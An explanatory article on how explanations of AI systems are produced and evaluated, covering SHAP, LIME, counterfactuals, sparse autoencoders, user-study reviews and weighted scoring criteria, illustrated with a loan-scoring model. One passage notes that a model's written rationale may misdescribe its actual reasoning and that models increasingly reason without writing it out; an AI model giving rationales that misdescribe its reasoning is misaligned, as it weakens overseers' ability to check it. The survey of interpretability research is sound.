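# Evaluating explanations of AI systems: why there is no common standard and what behavioural benchmarks would measure

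## Explanations of AI systems and the ways of testing them

An explanation of an AI system is an account of why the system gave a particular output (a local explanation) or of how it behaves in general (a global one). The field of explainable AI (XAI) develops methods for producing such accounts, because the full description of a modern model is useless to a reader. Gilpin, Bau and colleagues point out in *Explaining Explanations* (2018) that anyone can explain a neural network completely by publishing all its parameters and operations. ResNet, a popular image classifier, has about 50 million parameters and carries out some ten billion operations to label one picture. Every explanation method therefore leaves out nearly everything, and the people who test explanations want to know whether what remains is true of the model and useful to somebody.

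### One refusal, four explanations

Suppose a bank scores loan applications with a model simple enough to write down. The score is 20, plus the applicant's income in thousands of pounds, minus twice her existing debt in thousands, plus three points for each year in her current job. The bank lends at 60 or above. An applicant with an income of £30,000, debts of £10,000 and five years in her job scores 45, and the bank refuses her. (A real lending model may have far more inputs and no readable formula, which is why a bank would want an explanation method at all.)

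*Feature attribution* gives each input a share of the output. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced one of the standard methods, SHAP. It starts from the model's average output and assigns each input a contribution, so that the contributions add up to the output in hand. In a model that is a plain weighted sum of independent inputs, the contribution of input *i* is its weight times its distance from the average:

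$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - E[x_i])$$

In more complicated models an input's contribution depends on which other inputs come before it, and SHAP averages over all possible orders. If the bank's average applicant scores 64, the refusal breaks down like this:

| Input | This applicant | Average applicant | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (£000) | 30 | 42 | 1 | −12 |
| Debt (£000) | 10 | 5 | −2 | −10 |
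| Years in job | 5 | 4 | 3 | +3 |

The contributions sum to −19, which lowers the score from 64 to 45. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presented LIME, the other standard method, which produces a similar list by running the model on altered versions of the application and fitting a simple model to the outputs for versions close to the original. From either list, the applicant learns that her income counted most against her, but not what would have got her the loan. An average income would have raised her score to 57, which is still too low for approval.

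A *counterfactual explanation* supplies that missing piece. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, define it as a statement that the output would have been different if certain inputs had taken other values and everything else had stayed the same. Several such statements can be true of one decision. This applicant would have had her loan with an income of £45,000, with debts of £2,500, or with £5,000 less debt and £5,000 more income. Wachter and colleagues take the smallest change as the ideal, but they concede that a varied set of counterfactuals is often more informative. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) raises the harder objection that the applicant needs the change that is easiest for her to make, and a bank has no obvious way of knowing which one that is. *Counterfactual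 Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) notes that the advice also holds only if the bank is still using the same model when she applies again.

A *written rationale* is a reason in ordinary prose, usually from a language model, such as "We declined this application because income is low relative to existing debts." Anyone can read it, but there is no guarantee that it describes what happened inside the model. The gap between the rationale and the model's actual reasoning may be growing. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from the AI company Anthropic, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. As models improve at this, readers can infer less from what they write.

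*Concept-based and internal-feature explanations* instead draw on the model's internal computations. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) describes one such method. An analyst who suspects that "unstable employment" matters collects applications that show it and a random set for contrast, then trains a simple classifier to distinguish the two sets using the model's internal activations (the numbers the network computes on the way to its output). The classifier gives a direction in the space of activations that represents the concept, and the analyst can test how much the refusal depends on that direction.

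A sparse autoencoder doesn't require the analyst to list candidate features in advance. It is a small neural network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few of them at a time. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used this technique because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, and they found the learned features easier to interpret. The features are named afterwards, typically by a language model given the texts that activate each one most.

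Such an explanation of the refusal might report that features labelled "credit risk" and "gender" were active. Tatsat and Shater, two analysts at Barclays, tried something close to this in *Beyond the Black Box* (2025), using a handful of invented loan sentences. Bias-related features made up 41 per cent of the active features on a sentence that called a single mother with irregular income a high risk, and the system flagged it. The figure was still 28 per cent for a harmless sentence about a stable job and a good credit score. The difference between biased and neutral wording was therefore modest, and the test involved no actual lending decisions.

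A newer technique turns activations directly into text without using a dictionary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that these descriptions can reveal a user's gender or occupation when a model can infer them from context. For a bank worried about discrimination, such a description is more useful than an explanation about affordability, provided it is accurate. However, the training procedure does not directly reward that kind of accuracy.

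### Why anyone needs an explanation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) is the usual starting point for evaluation. It defines interpretability as the ability to explain or present something "in understandable terms to a human", and argues that people often don't need it, either because mistakes have minor consequences or because engineers have studied the problem so thoroughly that people trust the system anyway. For example, software that sorts letters by postcode and aircraft collision avoidance systems both run without giving explanations.

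Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that explanations are needed when the problem statement is incomplete. An explanation gives a person the chance to notice what the formal objective left out. Incompleteness differs from uncertainty, which can be quantified, as when a bank estimates the probability that an applicant will repay. If the bank also wants its model to be fair, it may have no formula that captures everything it means by "fair", and even if it protects the groups it has thought of, the model may have picked up a bias that nobody considered. Doshi-Velez and Kim find the same gap in safety, where engineers cannot list every situation in which a system might fail, and in systems that optimise a proxy for the real goal, such as a clinical model that optimises cholesterol control without accounting for whether patients will take the pills.

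This argument implies that people want explanations most where they lack a full measure of success, so anyone scoring explanations has to settle for a partial measure. If the bank had a complete test for fairness, for example, it would run the test and could do without the explanation. The argument also depends on explanations exposing gaps, but they can just as easily hide them. Gilpin and colleagues call it unethical to win trust with a simplified description whose limits users cannot understand.

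### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by how close they come to real use. The closest is *application-grounded* evaluation, which tests explanations with real users on real tasks. For the loan model, this could mean giving lawyers actual refusals, with and without explanations, and counting how many cases of discrimination they find. Explanations written by a human colleague are a useful comparison. These studies are slow and expensive because they need experts' time and careful design. A good result is strong evidence about the task tested, but much weaker evidence about other tasks.

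*Human-grounded* evaluation still uses human participants but simplifies the task. Lay volunteers might look at made-up applications and predict what the model will do. They cost less than loan lawyers and there are more of them, and the experimenter can vary one thing at a time, such as reading time. The result shows whether people can understand an explanation in general, but not whether this carries over to lawyers working on a real file. Doshi-Velez and Kim list how to simplify a task while preserving its essentials as an open problem.

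*Functionally-grounded* evaluation scores explanations with a formula instead of testing them on people. The formula might measure how few inputs the explanation mentions, or how stable it stays when the application changes slightly. This takes little effort, and anyone can repeat it. But a short explanation is better only if people have been shown to do better with short ones, so Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend this level mainly for kinds of model that earlier human experiments have validated, for immature methods, and for cases where experiments on people would be unethical. Yet *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) describes evaluation without people as the dominant approach in the literature. Doshi-Velez and Kim originally proposed that the levels inform one another, with a large table of real tasks against methods to show which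 formulas are reliable proxies for quality.

### What a test records

The level of an evaluation determines who takes part, and the experimenter separately chooses which of three kinds of measure to record. A *computational score* is calculated from the explanation and the model, with no reader involved. *Self-report* is what readers say about an explanation, such as that it was clear, that it satisfied them, or that they trust the system more. A *behavioural measure* is based on what readers do, such as the predictions they get right or the errors they find. Two human-grounded studies can therefore record different things. For example, one might ask which of two explanations people prefer, while the other tests whether people can predict what the model will do. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) surveys user studies and separates people's ratings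 of their own understanding from tests of it.

There are good reasons to measure self-report and behaviour separately. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) cites early research in which users were about as satisfied with placebo explanations, which look like explanations but carry no information about the model, as with informative ones. A study that compares explanations with no explanation may therefore measure little more than how much people like being told something.

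Stefanowski describes a survey with a related problem. The 148 respondents saw photographs of animals with the regions that supposedly drove an image classifier's decision, and picked the explanations they thought best. The ProtoPNet method scored highest, with 1,045 points, while the other two methods scored 763 and 643. The choices also correlated with the body parts respondents had said they expected to matter, such as a tiger's stripes or an elephant's trunk. Those are sensible things to look for in an animal, but a classifier may have relied on the grass behind it, and a preference vote doesn't measure whether a method reveals this.

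The vote does not measure *faithfulness*, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the model's output. If the model refused the application because of income and debt, an explanation that attributes the refusal to the applicant's postcode is unfaithful, however reasonable it sounds. Many papers use "fidelity" to mean faithfulness, yet calculate it by checking whether a simplified copy of the model gives the same outputs as the original. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, object that matching outputs do not show that the copy produces them for the same reasons. If poorer applicants cluster in certain postcodes, a copy that uses only postcodes could reproduce most of the bank's refusals while being wrong about what caused them.

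Two behavioural tests recur in the literature, both in Doshi-Velez and Kim's list. In *forward simulation*, the reader sees an explanation and an input and predicts the model's output. For example, the reader might predict whether the model will lend to someone with an income of £50,000, debts of £12,000 and two years in her job. She scores 52, so it will not, and a reader who had concluded that the model's decisions depend mostly on income would probably get this wrong. The right answer is whatever the model does, even if the reader thinks the bank ought to lend. Since readers can guess many outputs unaided, experimenters often subtract readers' accuracy without explanations from their accuracy with them. The difference is called the *simulatability gain*.

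*Counterfactual simulation* starts from an output that the reader already knows. Doshi-Velez and Kim's version asks what would have to change for the model to give a desired output instead. A variant turns this round and has the reader predict the effect of a given change: if the refused applicant pays her debts down to £4,000, does she get the loan? (No; she reaches 57.)

### Benchmarks and the missing answer key

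Elsewhere in machine learning, researchers settle which method is better with a benchmark. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace the practice to the late 1980s, when DARPA, the American defence research agency, wanted to know whether the projects it paid for were making progress. They list four components: a task, a standard dataset with a part held back for evaluation, a metric, and a public ranking. In MNIST, a classic example, the task is to recognise handwritten digits, and current methods get about 99.87 per cent of them right. The score is an average error,

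$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{|D_e|}\sum_{(x_i,\,y_i)\in D_e} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the model's answer on item $i$ of the evaluation set $D_e$, $y_i$ is the correct answer, and $\ell$ measures how far apart they are. Everything rests on $y_i$. Somebody knows that the scribble is a seven, just as a bank eventually knows whether a borrower repaid.

No dataset of past loans records the correct explanation for a model's output, and it is hard to see how anyone could add it. Experts could mark the inputs that *should* matter, but Miró-Nicolau and colleagues warn against confusing the ground truth about what determines whether people repay with the ground truth about what influences the model. An explanation has to match the model, including any faulty patterns it has learned.

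The obvious way to find out what influences a model is to remove an input and see how the output changes. On real data, researchers must first decide what counts as removal. Setting the refused applicant's income to zero lowers her score by 30 points, so her income was helping her. Replacing it with the average income raises her score by 12, so her income was hurting her. Both calculations are correct, but they compare her income with different values. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one method of additive attribution satisfies three reasonable requirements, but their proof takes the treatment of absent inputs as given. Researchers can avoid the problem by using artificial data that still looks natural after a part is removed, but the results then show only how methods perform on artificial data. Even a perfect attribution would not show whether the applicant needed an attribution or a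 counterfactual.

Simulation tests can be scored without knowing the right explanation. The experimenter runs the model on a new application and checks whether the reader predicted the result, so $y_i$ becomes the model's own output. The score depends on both the explanation and the reader. For example, the table of contributions above might be enough for a loan officer to predict the next decision but not for the applicant to do so.

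## What reviews of the literature find

A simulation test needs people to read the explanations, and most researchers who propose an explanation method never recruit any. Several teams have counted how papers in the field evaluate explanations, and they found three distinct problems. Many papers include no test with people. When there is one, its design is often too weak to support the conclusion. And most studies, well designed or not, use their own measures, so their results can't be compared. Solving one of these problems does little for the others. If every paper included a user study but each used its own questionnaire, for example, the results still couldn't be compared.

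### Anecdotes and twelve properties

In an early large review, *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), Nauta, Trienes and colleagues searched the titles of papers from twelve large computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. They narrowed the 606 matches by hand to 312 papers that introduced an explanation method. One in three of these offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few convincing-looking examples that may have been hand-picked. One in five included a user study.

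How convincing an explanation looks is a poor test of whether it is correct. Nauta and colleagues cite saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly affected an image classifier's output. These maps can closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a filter that traces outlines without using the classifier. Someone who sees the outline of a bird highlighted will probably conclude that the classifier relied on the bird.

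Nauta and colleagues also broke the idea of a good explanation down into twelve properties, so that authors could report how far an explanation has each of them instead of simply calling it interpretable:

| Group | Property | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Correctness | Whether the explanation matches what drove the model (faithfulness) |
| | Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour it accounts for |
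| | Consistency | Whether identical inputs get identical explanations |
| | Continuity | Whether similar inputs get similar explanations |
| | Contrastivity | Whether it shows why this output occurred and another did not |
| | Covariate complexity | Whether a person can make sense of the features it uses |
| Presentation | Compactness | How short it is |
| | Composition | Its format and organisation |
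| | Confidence | Whether it includes sound information about probability |
| User | Context | Whether it suits the user's needs and expertise |
| | Coherence | Whether it fits what the user already believes |
| | Controllability | Whether the user can interact with it or change it |

Some of these conflict with each other. The bank in the earlier example could publish its whole scoring formula, which would be complete, or name only the most damaging input, which would be compact. Coherence and correctness conflict whenever a model has learned something that people would not expect. Two papers can therefore both report good scores for their explanations and have no finding in common.

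### How many papers test explanations on people

*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) reports finding a test with people in 128 of 18,254 papers and preprints, or 0.7 per cent. The team worked with a professional librarian to search Scopus, a large database of academic papers, for terms such as "explainable AI" in titles and abstracts. A narrower search left 253 papers that also contained a phrase suggesting a test with people. Three people scored each of these by hand, setting aside 16 as off topic and finding no human test in 109. Suh told MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, that they had expected 30 or 40 per cent. The laboratory's news article gives the number of papers with a human test as 126, but the published paper has 128.

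The figure is almost certainly too low because of how the narrower search worked. It required a word such as "human" or "user" just before "experiment", "test", "trial", "evaluation", "validation", "feedback" or "interview", so it did not match "user study" or "participants". The search therefore missed any abstract that reports a user study with 200 participants but contains none of the listed phrases, and any paper that describes its experiment only in the main text. Suh and colleagues did not score the roughly 18,000 papers that their search left out, so they had no way of knowing whether, as they claim, fewer than eight of every 1,000 papers that do not explicitly mention humans provide evidence from people.

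The 18,254 total is also flawed because it includes any paper with the right words in its title or abstract, whether or not the paper proposes an explanation for people to read. Suh and colleagues accept that a scientist who uses explanations to find patterns in data may not need a user study, since experts can check the discovery directly. They believe such papers are a small minority but have not counted them.

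Other searches found far more tests than one would expect if 128 were close to the true total. Rong and colleagues searched for "user study" and "participant" and found 97 suitable papers in nine venues over five years. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) covers 82 papers from one field of application. In *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025) analysed 607 papers with user studies, nearly five times as many as Suh and colleagues found. That would be 3.3 per cent of 18,254, although the two teams drew on different pools of papers. Suh and colleagues anticipated the objection and replied that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7 per cent, which is a fair defence of their general point but not of the number in their title.

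Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, avoided the keyword problem by having a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed. They covered 617 explainability papers from recent editions of three leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. By this count, 77 per cent of the papers proposed a new method, 56 per cent claimed to test faithfulness, and 11 per cent claimed a user study.

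Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 22, or 88 per cent. With so small a sample, the true accuracy could be anywhere between about 70 and 96 per cent. The model was probably more reliable at identifying user studies than this check suggests. If it had wrongly answered "yes" for 12 per cent of the papers without a user study, the reported share would have been at least 12 per cent even if no paper had included one. The share was also steady across the six conference editions, at between 9 and 11 per cent. In smaller samples from CVPR, a computer vision conference, and ACL, a language processing conference, it was between 19 and 20 per cent.

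In medical imaging, the pattern is roughly the reverse of the one at machine learning conferences, where computational tests are common and evaluation by people is rare. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 371 studies that applied explanation methods to scans such as mammograms and CT images, excluding studies that mentioned explainability only in passing. It found some validation of the explanations in 193, just over half. Experts or users validated them in 104 studies, 74 used a mixture of approaches, 10 used only quantitative metrics and 8 compared the explanations with clinical knowledge. (These add up to 196, so a few studies may be counted twice.) Some of the 74 mixed studies may also have used metrics. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 review of medical imaging more broadly, found no formal metrics for explanations in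 92 per cent of its studies.

| Review | Papers | How the reviewers judged them | Tested on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 that introduced a method, 2014–2020 | Read by hand | about 20% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 with explainability terms | Keyword search, then 253 scored by hand | 0.7% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 from three machine learning conferences | Language model | 11% |
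| Fotopoulos and colleagues | 371 on cancer imaging | Read by hand | 28%, or up to 48% with mixed approaches |

The difference between 20 and 11 per cent does not show a decline. Nauta and colleagues included CVPR and ACL among their twelve conferences, and at those two Moshkovitz and colleagues found a share close to the older figure. A reasonable summary is that between a tenth and a fifth of explainability papers at large computer science conferences report a test with people.

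None of these counts shows whether explanations work. Suh and colleagues gave papers credit for testing an explanation on people regardless of the result, so a study in which no participant understood the explanation would still count as validation. A paper without a user study also isn't necessarily flawed. Suh and colleagues compare untested explanations to drugs sold without clinical trials, which is a fair comparison for a system that a hospital is about to install. But many pharmacology papers are about molecules or mice, and nobody expects those to include a clinical trial.

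Nauta and colleagues collect several arguments for evaluating explanations without human participants at first. User studies favour simple explanations that match what people expect over more accurate ones. An early trial can lead researchers to abandon a good idea. A developer can also generate thousands of variants of an explanation by changing a few settings, far more than anyone could test on volunteers. Sokol and Vogt (2024) argue in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* that the procedure that generates an explanation needs its own algorithmic validation, which a user study cannot replace. These arguments justify leaving user studies out of individual papers, but they are weaker grounds for leaving them out of a whole literature, because somebody eventually has to run them.

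### Weak designs

Pičulin and colleagues found serious gaps in the user studies in most of the 607 papers they reviewed. The studies typically lacked a baseline comparison, a placebo explanation, a discussion of their limitations, or what another team would need to reproduce them. Their participants and tasks were also very different from those in real use.

Each gap undermines a different inference. Suppose volunteers who see the bank's table of contributions predict 70 per cent of its decisions correctly. Without a baseline, nobody knows whether they would have predicted 68 per cent correctly with no table. Even if a baseline shows that the table helps, the table may help only by making people read the application more slowly, which a placebo table would do equally well. A placebo is even more necessary when a study measures satisfaction, because an empty explanation can satisfy people.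 If the volunteers are students, the result may not apply to loan officers, who have seen thousands of applications and have their own ideas about who repays.

Suh and colleagues found similar problems in the 128 papers that passed their test. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and three gave only an approximate number. Many recruited college students to judge systems meant for pilots, doctors or security analysts, while others relied on two or three experts. Some of the questions were unlikely to produce unfavourable answers. Many studies asked participants a yes-or-no question about whether the output was explainable, or had them choose between the study's own explanation and a plainly worse alternative with grammatical errors or faulty logic.

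*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) also reports that many user studies leave out participants' age, gender or familiarity with AI, do not describe the procedure clearly, or fail to specify the measures. A reviewer working from the published text can't tell whether such a study was badly run or just incompletely reported. Either way, the missing details make it harder to repeat the study or combine it with others.

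### Tests that do not share measures

*Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* (2024) shows that studies have little in common even after a strict selection. A search of five databases returned 3,103 results, or 1,655 without duplicates. The review included only studies with more than one participant and at least two conditions to compare, such as an explanation against none, and excluded image data, robots and chatbots. The remaining 73 papers contained 30 different components of a meaningful explanation, many of which overlapped and had different names.

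Only 19 of the 73 papers used an evaluation framework (a questionnaire, index or scale) that another paper in the sample also used. The true overlap is smaller, because papers that shared a framework often applied it differently. However, the search required words such as "trust", "understandable" or "meaningful" in the abstract, so it may have favoured studies of what people think of explanations over studies of what they do with them. Studies of the second kind can count correct predictions, which doesn't require a questionnaire.

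Reusing a measure also doesn't make it good, and a framework could become standard simply because it came first. Sokol and Vogt complain that researchers tend to reuse questionable protocols from earlier user studies.

On the computational side, too, the 56 per cent of papers that claimed to test faithfulness did not all run the same test. Moshkovitz and colleagues list several common tests for saliency maps: scrambling the model's parameters to see whether the map changes, altering the highlighted parts of the input, or removing those parts and retraining the model. A method can pass one test and fail another, so two papers can reach opposite conclusions about it without either making a mistake.

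Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 people who had used or studied explanation methods, about seven in ten of them academics. Respondents could choose more than one answer when asked how they had checked that their explanations were correct. Fifteen said they had compared them with expert knowledge, 13 had run sanity checks, 12 had used a quantitative metric and 4 had run a user study. Eight had not checked at all, and five of those had assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations. Asked about difficulties, 15 of the 34 said they had not known how to check an explanation's quality.

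Yet 15 also said the explanations had helped them significantly, 11 said moderately, and only one said not at all. Explanations may be useful in ways that are hard to measure, as when a developer spots a bug and fixes it. But Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that satisfied users may have been more likely to answer the survey, and that earlier research found data scientists enthusiastic about explanation tools they had misunderstood. With 34 respondents, the survey can show that the confusion exists but not how common it is.

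### Varied measures and varied purposes

Some inconsistency between measures may be justified. A developer looking for a bug, an auditor looking for discrimination and an applicant who wants a loan need different things from an explanation, so one test is unlikely to suit all of them. Nauta and colleagues accept that the best measures could depend on the domain, the type of data, the user's background and the question. Moshkovitz and colleagues say the spread of methods in their survey may reflect legitimate variation. They do not want a single universal benchmark, although their list of open problems includes finding an equivalent of ImageNet, the image collection that computer vision researchers used as a common benchmark.

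The reply is partly right, since there is direct evidence that people want different qualities from an explanation in different situations. It is less clear how much of the variety this explains. According to the review of 73 studies, measures need not change between domains, because whether users find an explanation understandable or trustworthy matters equally in medicine and finance. Differences in purpose also do not easily explain the overlapping names found in that review. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, the most common reasons for choosing a particular method were that it was easy to implement or well documented (18 of the 34) and that it was popular (16), neither of which has much to do with what the reader needs.

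If differences in purpose explained the variety, papers with the same purpose should use similar measures. The reviews rarely sort papers by purpose, so their totals can't show whether this is true, but a small check is possible in one narrow field. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, a 2026 review, lists how individual studies of breast X-rays evaluated their explanations. Some of the differences fit the studies' purposes. One study of cancer detection tested whether saliency maps pointed to the lesions that radiologists had marked, with scores between 0.30 and 0.41. Another study predicted cancer risk up to five years ahead, so it had no such lesion to point to and instead measured agreement with an established risk model. But the review also lists two systems that did nearly the same job, classifying masses in the breast. One study presented pictures that fitted the way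 radiologists describe lesions, while the other compared its system's explanations with the attention of a black-box model, so a radiologist choosing between the systems would have no common score to use.

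## Why the criteria differ between purposes, users and domains

If the best explanation depends on its purpose, people should rank the qualities of an explanation differently when they imagine different uses for it. *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested this with one survey of experts and one of ordinary investors. The rankings changed with the purpose. The surveys found no significant difference between domains such as lending and medicine, but their samples were too small to rule one out.

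### What people say they want

For the expert survey, Liao and colleagues wrote to 25 researchers who had published on explainable AI and asked them to pass the invitation on. Thirty-five people took part, 32 of them researchers, and 22 called themselves very knowledgeable about the subject. Each read about one of five AI applications, chosen at random: software that recommends investments, assesses loan applications, picks job candidates to interview, diagnoses common diseases or estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. They then considered six purposes for which somebody might want explanations from that system. (Two of them had no experience of building models and skipped the purpose of improving one.)

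For each purpose, the experts rated 12 criteria from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important). Faithfulness, completeness, stability across similar cases, compactness and coherence resemble properties on the list that Nauta and colleagues drew up. The others were comprehensibility, interactivity, novelty, personalisation, actionability (whether the explanation helps the reader decide what to do next), communication of the model's uncertainty, and translucence, which means openness about the explanation's own limits. The experts' average ratings for six of the criteria were as follows:

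| Purpose | Faithfulness | Completeness | Stability | Comprehensibility | Interactivity | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving the model | 4.61 | 3.67 | 4.27 | 3.94 | 3.33 | 4.24 |
| Judging what the system can and cannot do | 4.09 | 3.23 | 4.00 | 4.20 | 3.80 | 4.29 |
| Making a decision with its help | 4.14 | 3.11 | 3.83 | 3.97 | 4.29 | 4.26 |
| Adjusting how it works for oneself | 4.26 | 3.80 | 4.00 | 3.63 | 4.31 | 4.31 |
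| Learning about the subject | 4.20 | 4.00 | 4.17 | 4.14 | 3.86 | 3.83 |
| Auditing the model | 4.54 | 4.37 | 3.83 | 3.49 | 3.89 | 4.00 |

Completeness varied most between purposes, ranking third of the 12 criteria for auditing, at 4.37, and last for decision support, at 3.11. One expert commented that completeness matters to someone who needs to understand the whole system, which a person making a single decision mostly doesn't. Faithfulness had the highest average overall but came fourth for judging a system's capabilities, behind translucence, uncertainty and comprehensibility. Another expert thought leaving out some details might help people who were new to a system.

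The statistical evidence for the general pattern is weaker than the completeness figures suggest. Liao and colleagues tested whether the importance of the criteria depended on the purpose and report a p-value of 0.038, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. They report the same test statistic, 3.351, for this test and a simpler one, but in this test that value would give a far smaller p-value, so either the statistic or the p-value must be a misprint. The 1.26-point gap for completeness is harder to attribute to chance, because the same 35 people gave both ratings.

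The second survey covered 32 people with experience of investing, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They learned the 12 criteria from examples about film recommendations, then rated them only for the investment system and for every purpose except improving the model. Their ratings shifted with the purpose much as the experts' did, with no significant difference between the groups. But the two groups disagreed about some criteria in general. For adjusting how the system works, investors rated personalisation 4.09 and experts rated it 2.94. For decision support, experts rated interactivity highest, at 4.29, while investors gave it 3.81. Liao and colleagues suggest that investors may want the system to offer the right level of detail without being asked. Researchers who choose criteria for users may therefore choose the wrong ones.

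Both groups gave high ratings to translucence and uncertainty for nearly every purpose, although few explanation methods provide either. A forward simulation test doesn't measure them. A reader may correctly predict that the bank's model will refuse an applicant without realising that the model's confidence was close to 50%. Liao and colleagues propose a direct test, in which readers judge from the explanation whether a prediction is uncertain and the experimenter compares their answers with the model's actual uncertainty.

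### Why the survey cannot rule out differences between domains

The expert survey was much better at detecting differences between purposes than between domains, because nearly every expert rated every purpose but each saw only one application. If the random assignment divided the experts evenly, seven people rated each application.

A rough calculation shows how little seven people can reveal. Suppose that experts' ratings of one criterion for one purpose have a standard deviation of one point, which is plausible on a five-point scale. The difference between two groups of seven then has a standard error of

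$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{7}+\tfrac{1}{7}} \approx 0.53$$

points. If experts really cared a full point more about completeness in medical diagnosis than in hiring, a simple comparison of the two groups would reach significance only about four times in ten. Liao and colleagues analysed all the ratings together, which helps somewhat, but it doesn't add people to any of the groups.

The design also made differences between domains less likely to appear. All five applications support high-stakes decisions about money, jobs, health or liberty, so the survey did not compare medicine with a lower-stakes domain such as film recommendations. The experts were specialists in explainable AI who had to imagine being an investor, a loan officer or a judge, and 18 of the 35 were no more than "somewhat confident" about answering for their application. They might have missed differences between actual emergency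 doctors and judges.

A larger sample would solve only some of these problems, because the survey measured what people said was important. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that these opinions may not match how the criteria affect behaviour. Respondents didn't have to choose between criteria, so they could rate both completeness and comprehensibility as very important even though a fuller explanation is often harder to follow. They may also misjudge what helps them. Both groups rated compactness near the bottom for most purposes, but a busy loan officer might still make better decisions with a shorter explanation. Testing this would require giving loan officers both versions and counting their mistakes.

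### Turning the ratings into a score

Liao and colleagues suggest a practical use for their ratings. A developer scores an explanation method on each criterion, weights the scores by how important each criterion is for a given purpose, and adds them up. Dividing by the total weight keeps the result between 0 and 1:

$$S_p = \frac{\sum_c w_{p,c}\, s_c}{\sum_c w_{p,c}}$$

Here $s_c$ is the method's score on criterion $c$, and $w_{p,c}$ is the importance of that criterion for purpose $p$.

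Take two invented methods and, for simplicity, only two criteria. Method A produces long technical reports, with a completeness of 0.9 and a comprehensibility of 0.4. Method B produces short summaries that score 0.5 and 0.8. For auditing, the experts' weights are 4.37 for completeness and 3.49 for comprehensibility, so method A scores (4.37 × 0.9 + 3.49 × 0.4) / 7.86, or 0.68. For decision support the weights are 3.11 and 3.97. The full results are:

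| | Completeness | Comprehensibility | Score for auditing | Score for decision support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Method B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

Which method is better depends on the purpose: method A is better for auditing and method B for decision support. A ranking that averaged the two purposes would hide this difference, and a team that chose the top-ranked method could end up with the wrong one for its purpose.

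The margins are thin, however. If method A's comprehensibility were 0.3 instead of 0.4, the two methods would tie for auditing, and few measures of comprehensibility are precise enough to distinguish those values. The weights are also inexact, because a criterion rated 4 ("important") isn't necessarily worth exactly twice as much as one rated 2 ("slightly important"). Some scores may not exist, since Liao and colleagues knew of no established way to measure how well an explanation communicates uncertainty.

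A weighted sum also lets strengths offset a disqualifying weakness. With all 12 criteria and the experts' weights for auditing, faithfulness accounts for about 11 per cent of the total, so an explanation with no faithfulness and perfect marks elsewhere would score 0.89 out of 1. Real explanations would rarely be this uneven, but a fluent written rationale could score well on comprehensibility, compactness and coherence while misdescribing the model. An auditor would do better to set a minimum for faithfulness and use the weighted sum only to compare the methods that pass.

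### Four readers of an explanation

Purpose is only part of what separates one reader from another. Readers also differ in how much time they have, what they already know, whether they care about one case or the whole model, what a mistake would cost, and whether they can check what they read. Four typical readers differ on nearly all of these:

| | Bedside clinician | Refused loan applicant | Bank's model validator | Model developer |
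|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Often minutes | Days or weeks | Weeks | Hours or days, repeatedly |
| Expertise | Medicine and this patient | Her own finances | Statistics and lending | The model and its training |
| Scope | One prediction | One decision | The whole model | A recurring error |
| Cost of a misleading explanation | Harm to a patient | A failed appeal or wasted savings | A faulty model that handles thousands of cases | Wasted work or a missed bug |
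| What the reader can check | The patient's condition | The data about her | The model's outputs on test cases | The effect of changing the model |

(A validator is an employee, independent of the developers, who decides whether a model is fit for use.)

Time and expertise determine how much detail a reader can use. One expert in the survey thought an explanation did not need to be as easy to understand when the user "has time to stop and think". Another thought interactivity mattered less to someone improving a model, who has the skills to investigate without it. Liao and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people making decisions under time pressure were less interested in explanations of the whole model. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that a model itself can be opaque to a patient or a doctor but clear to the engineers who built it.

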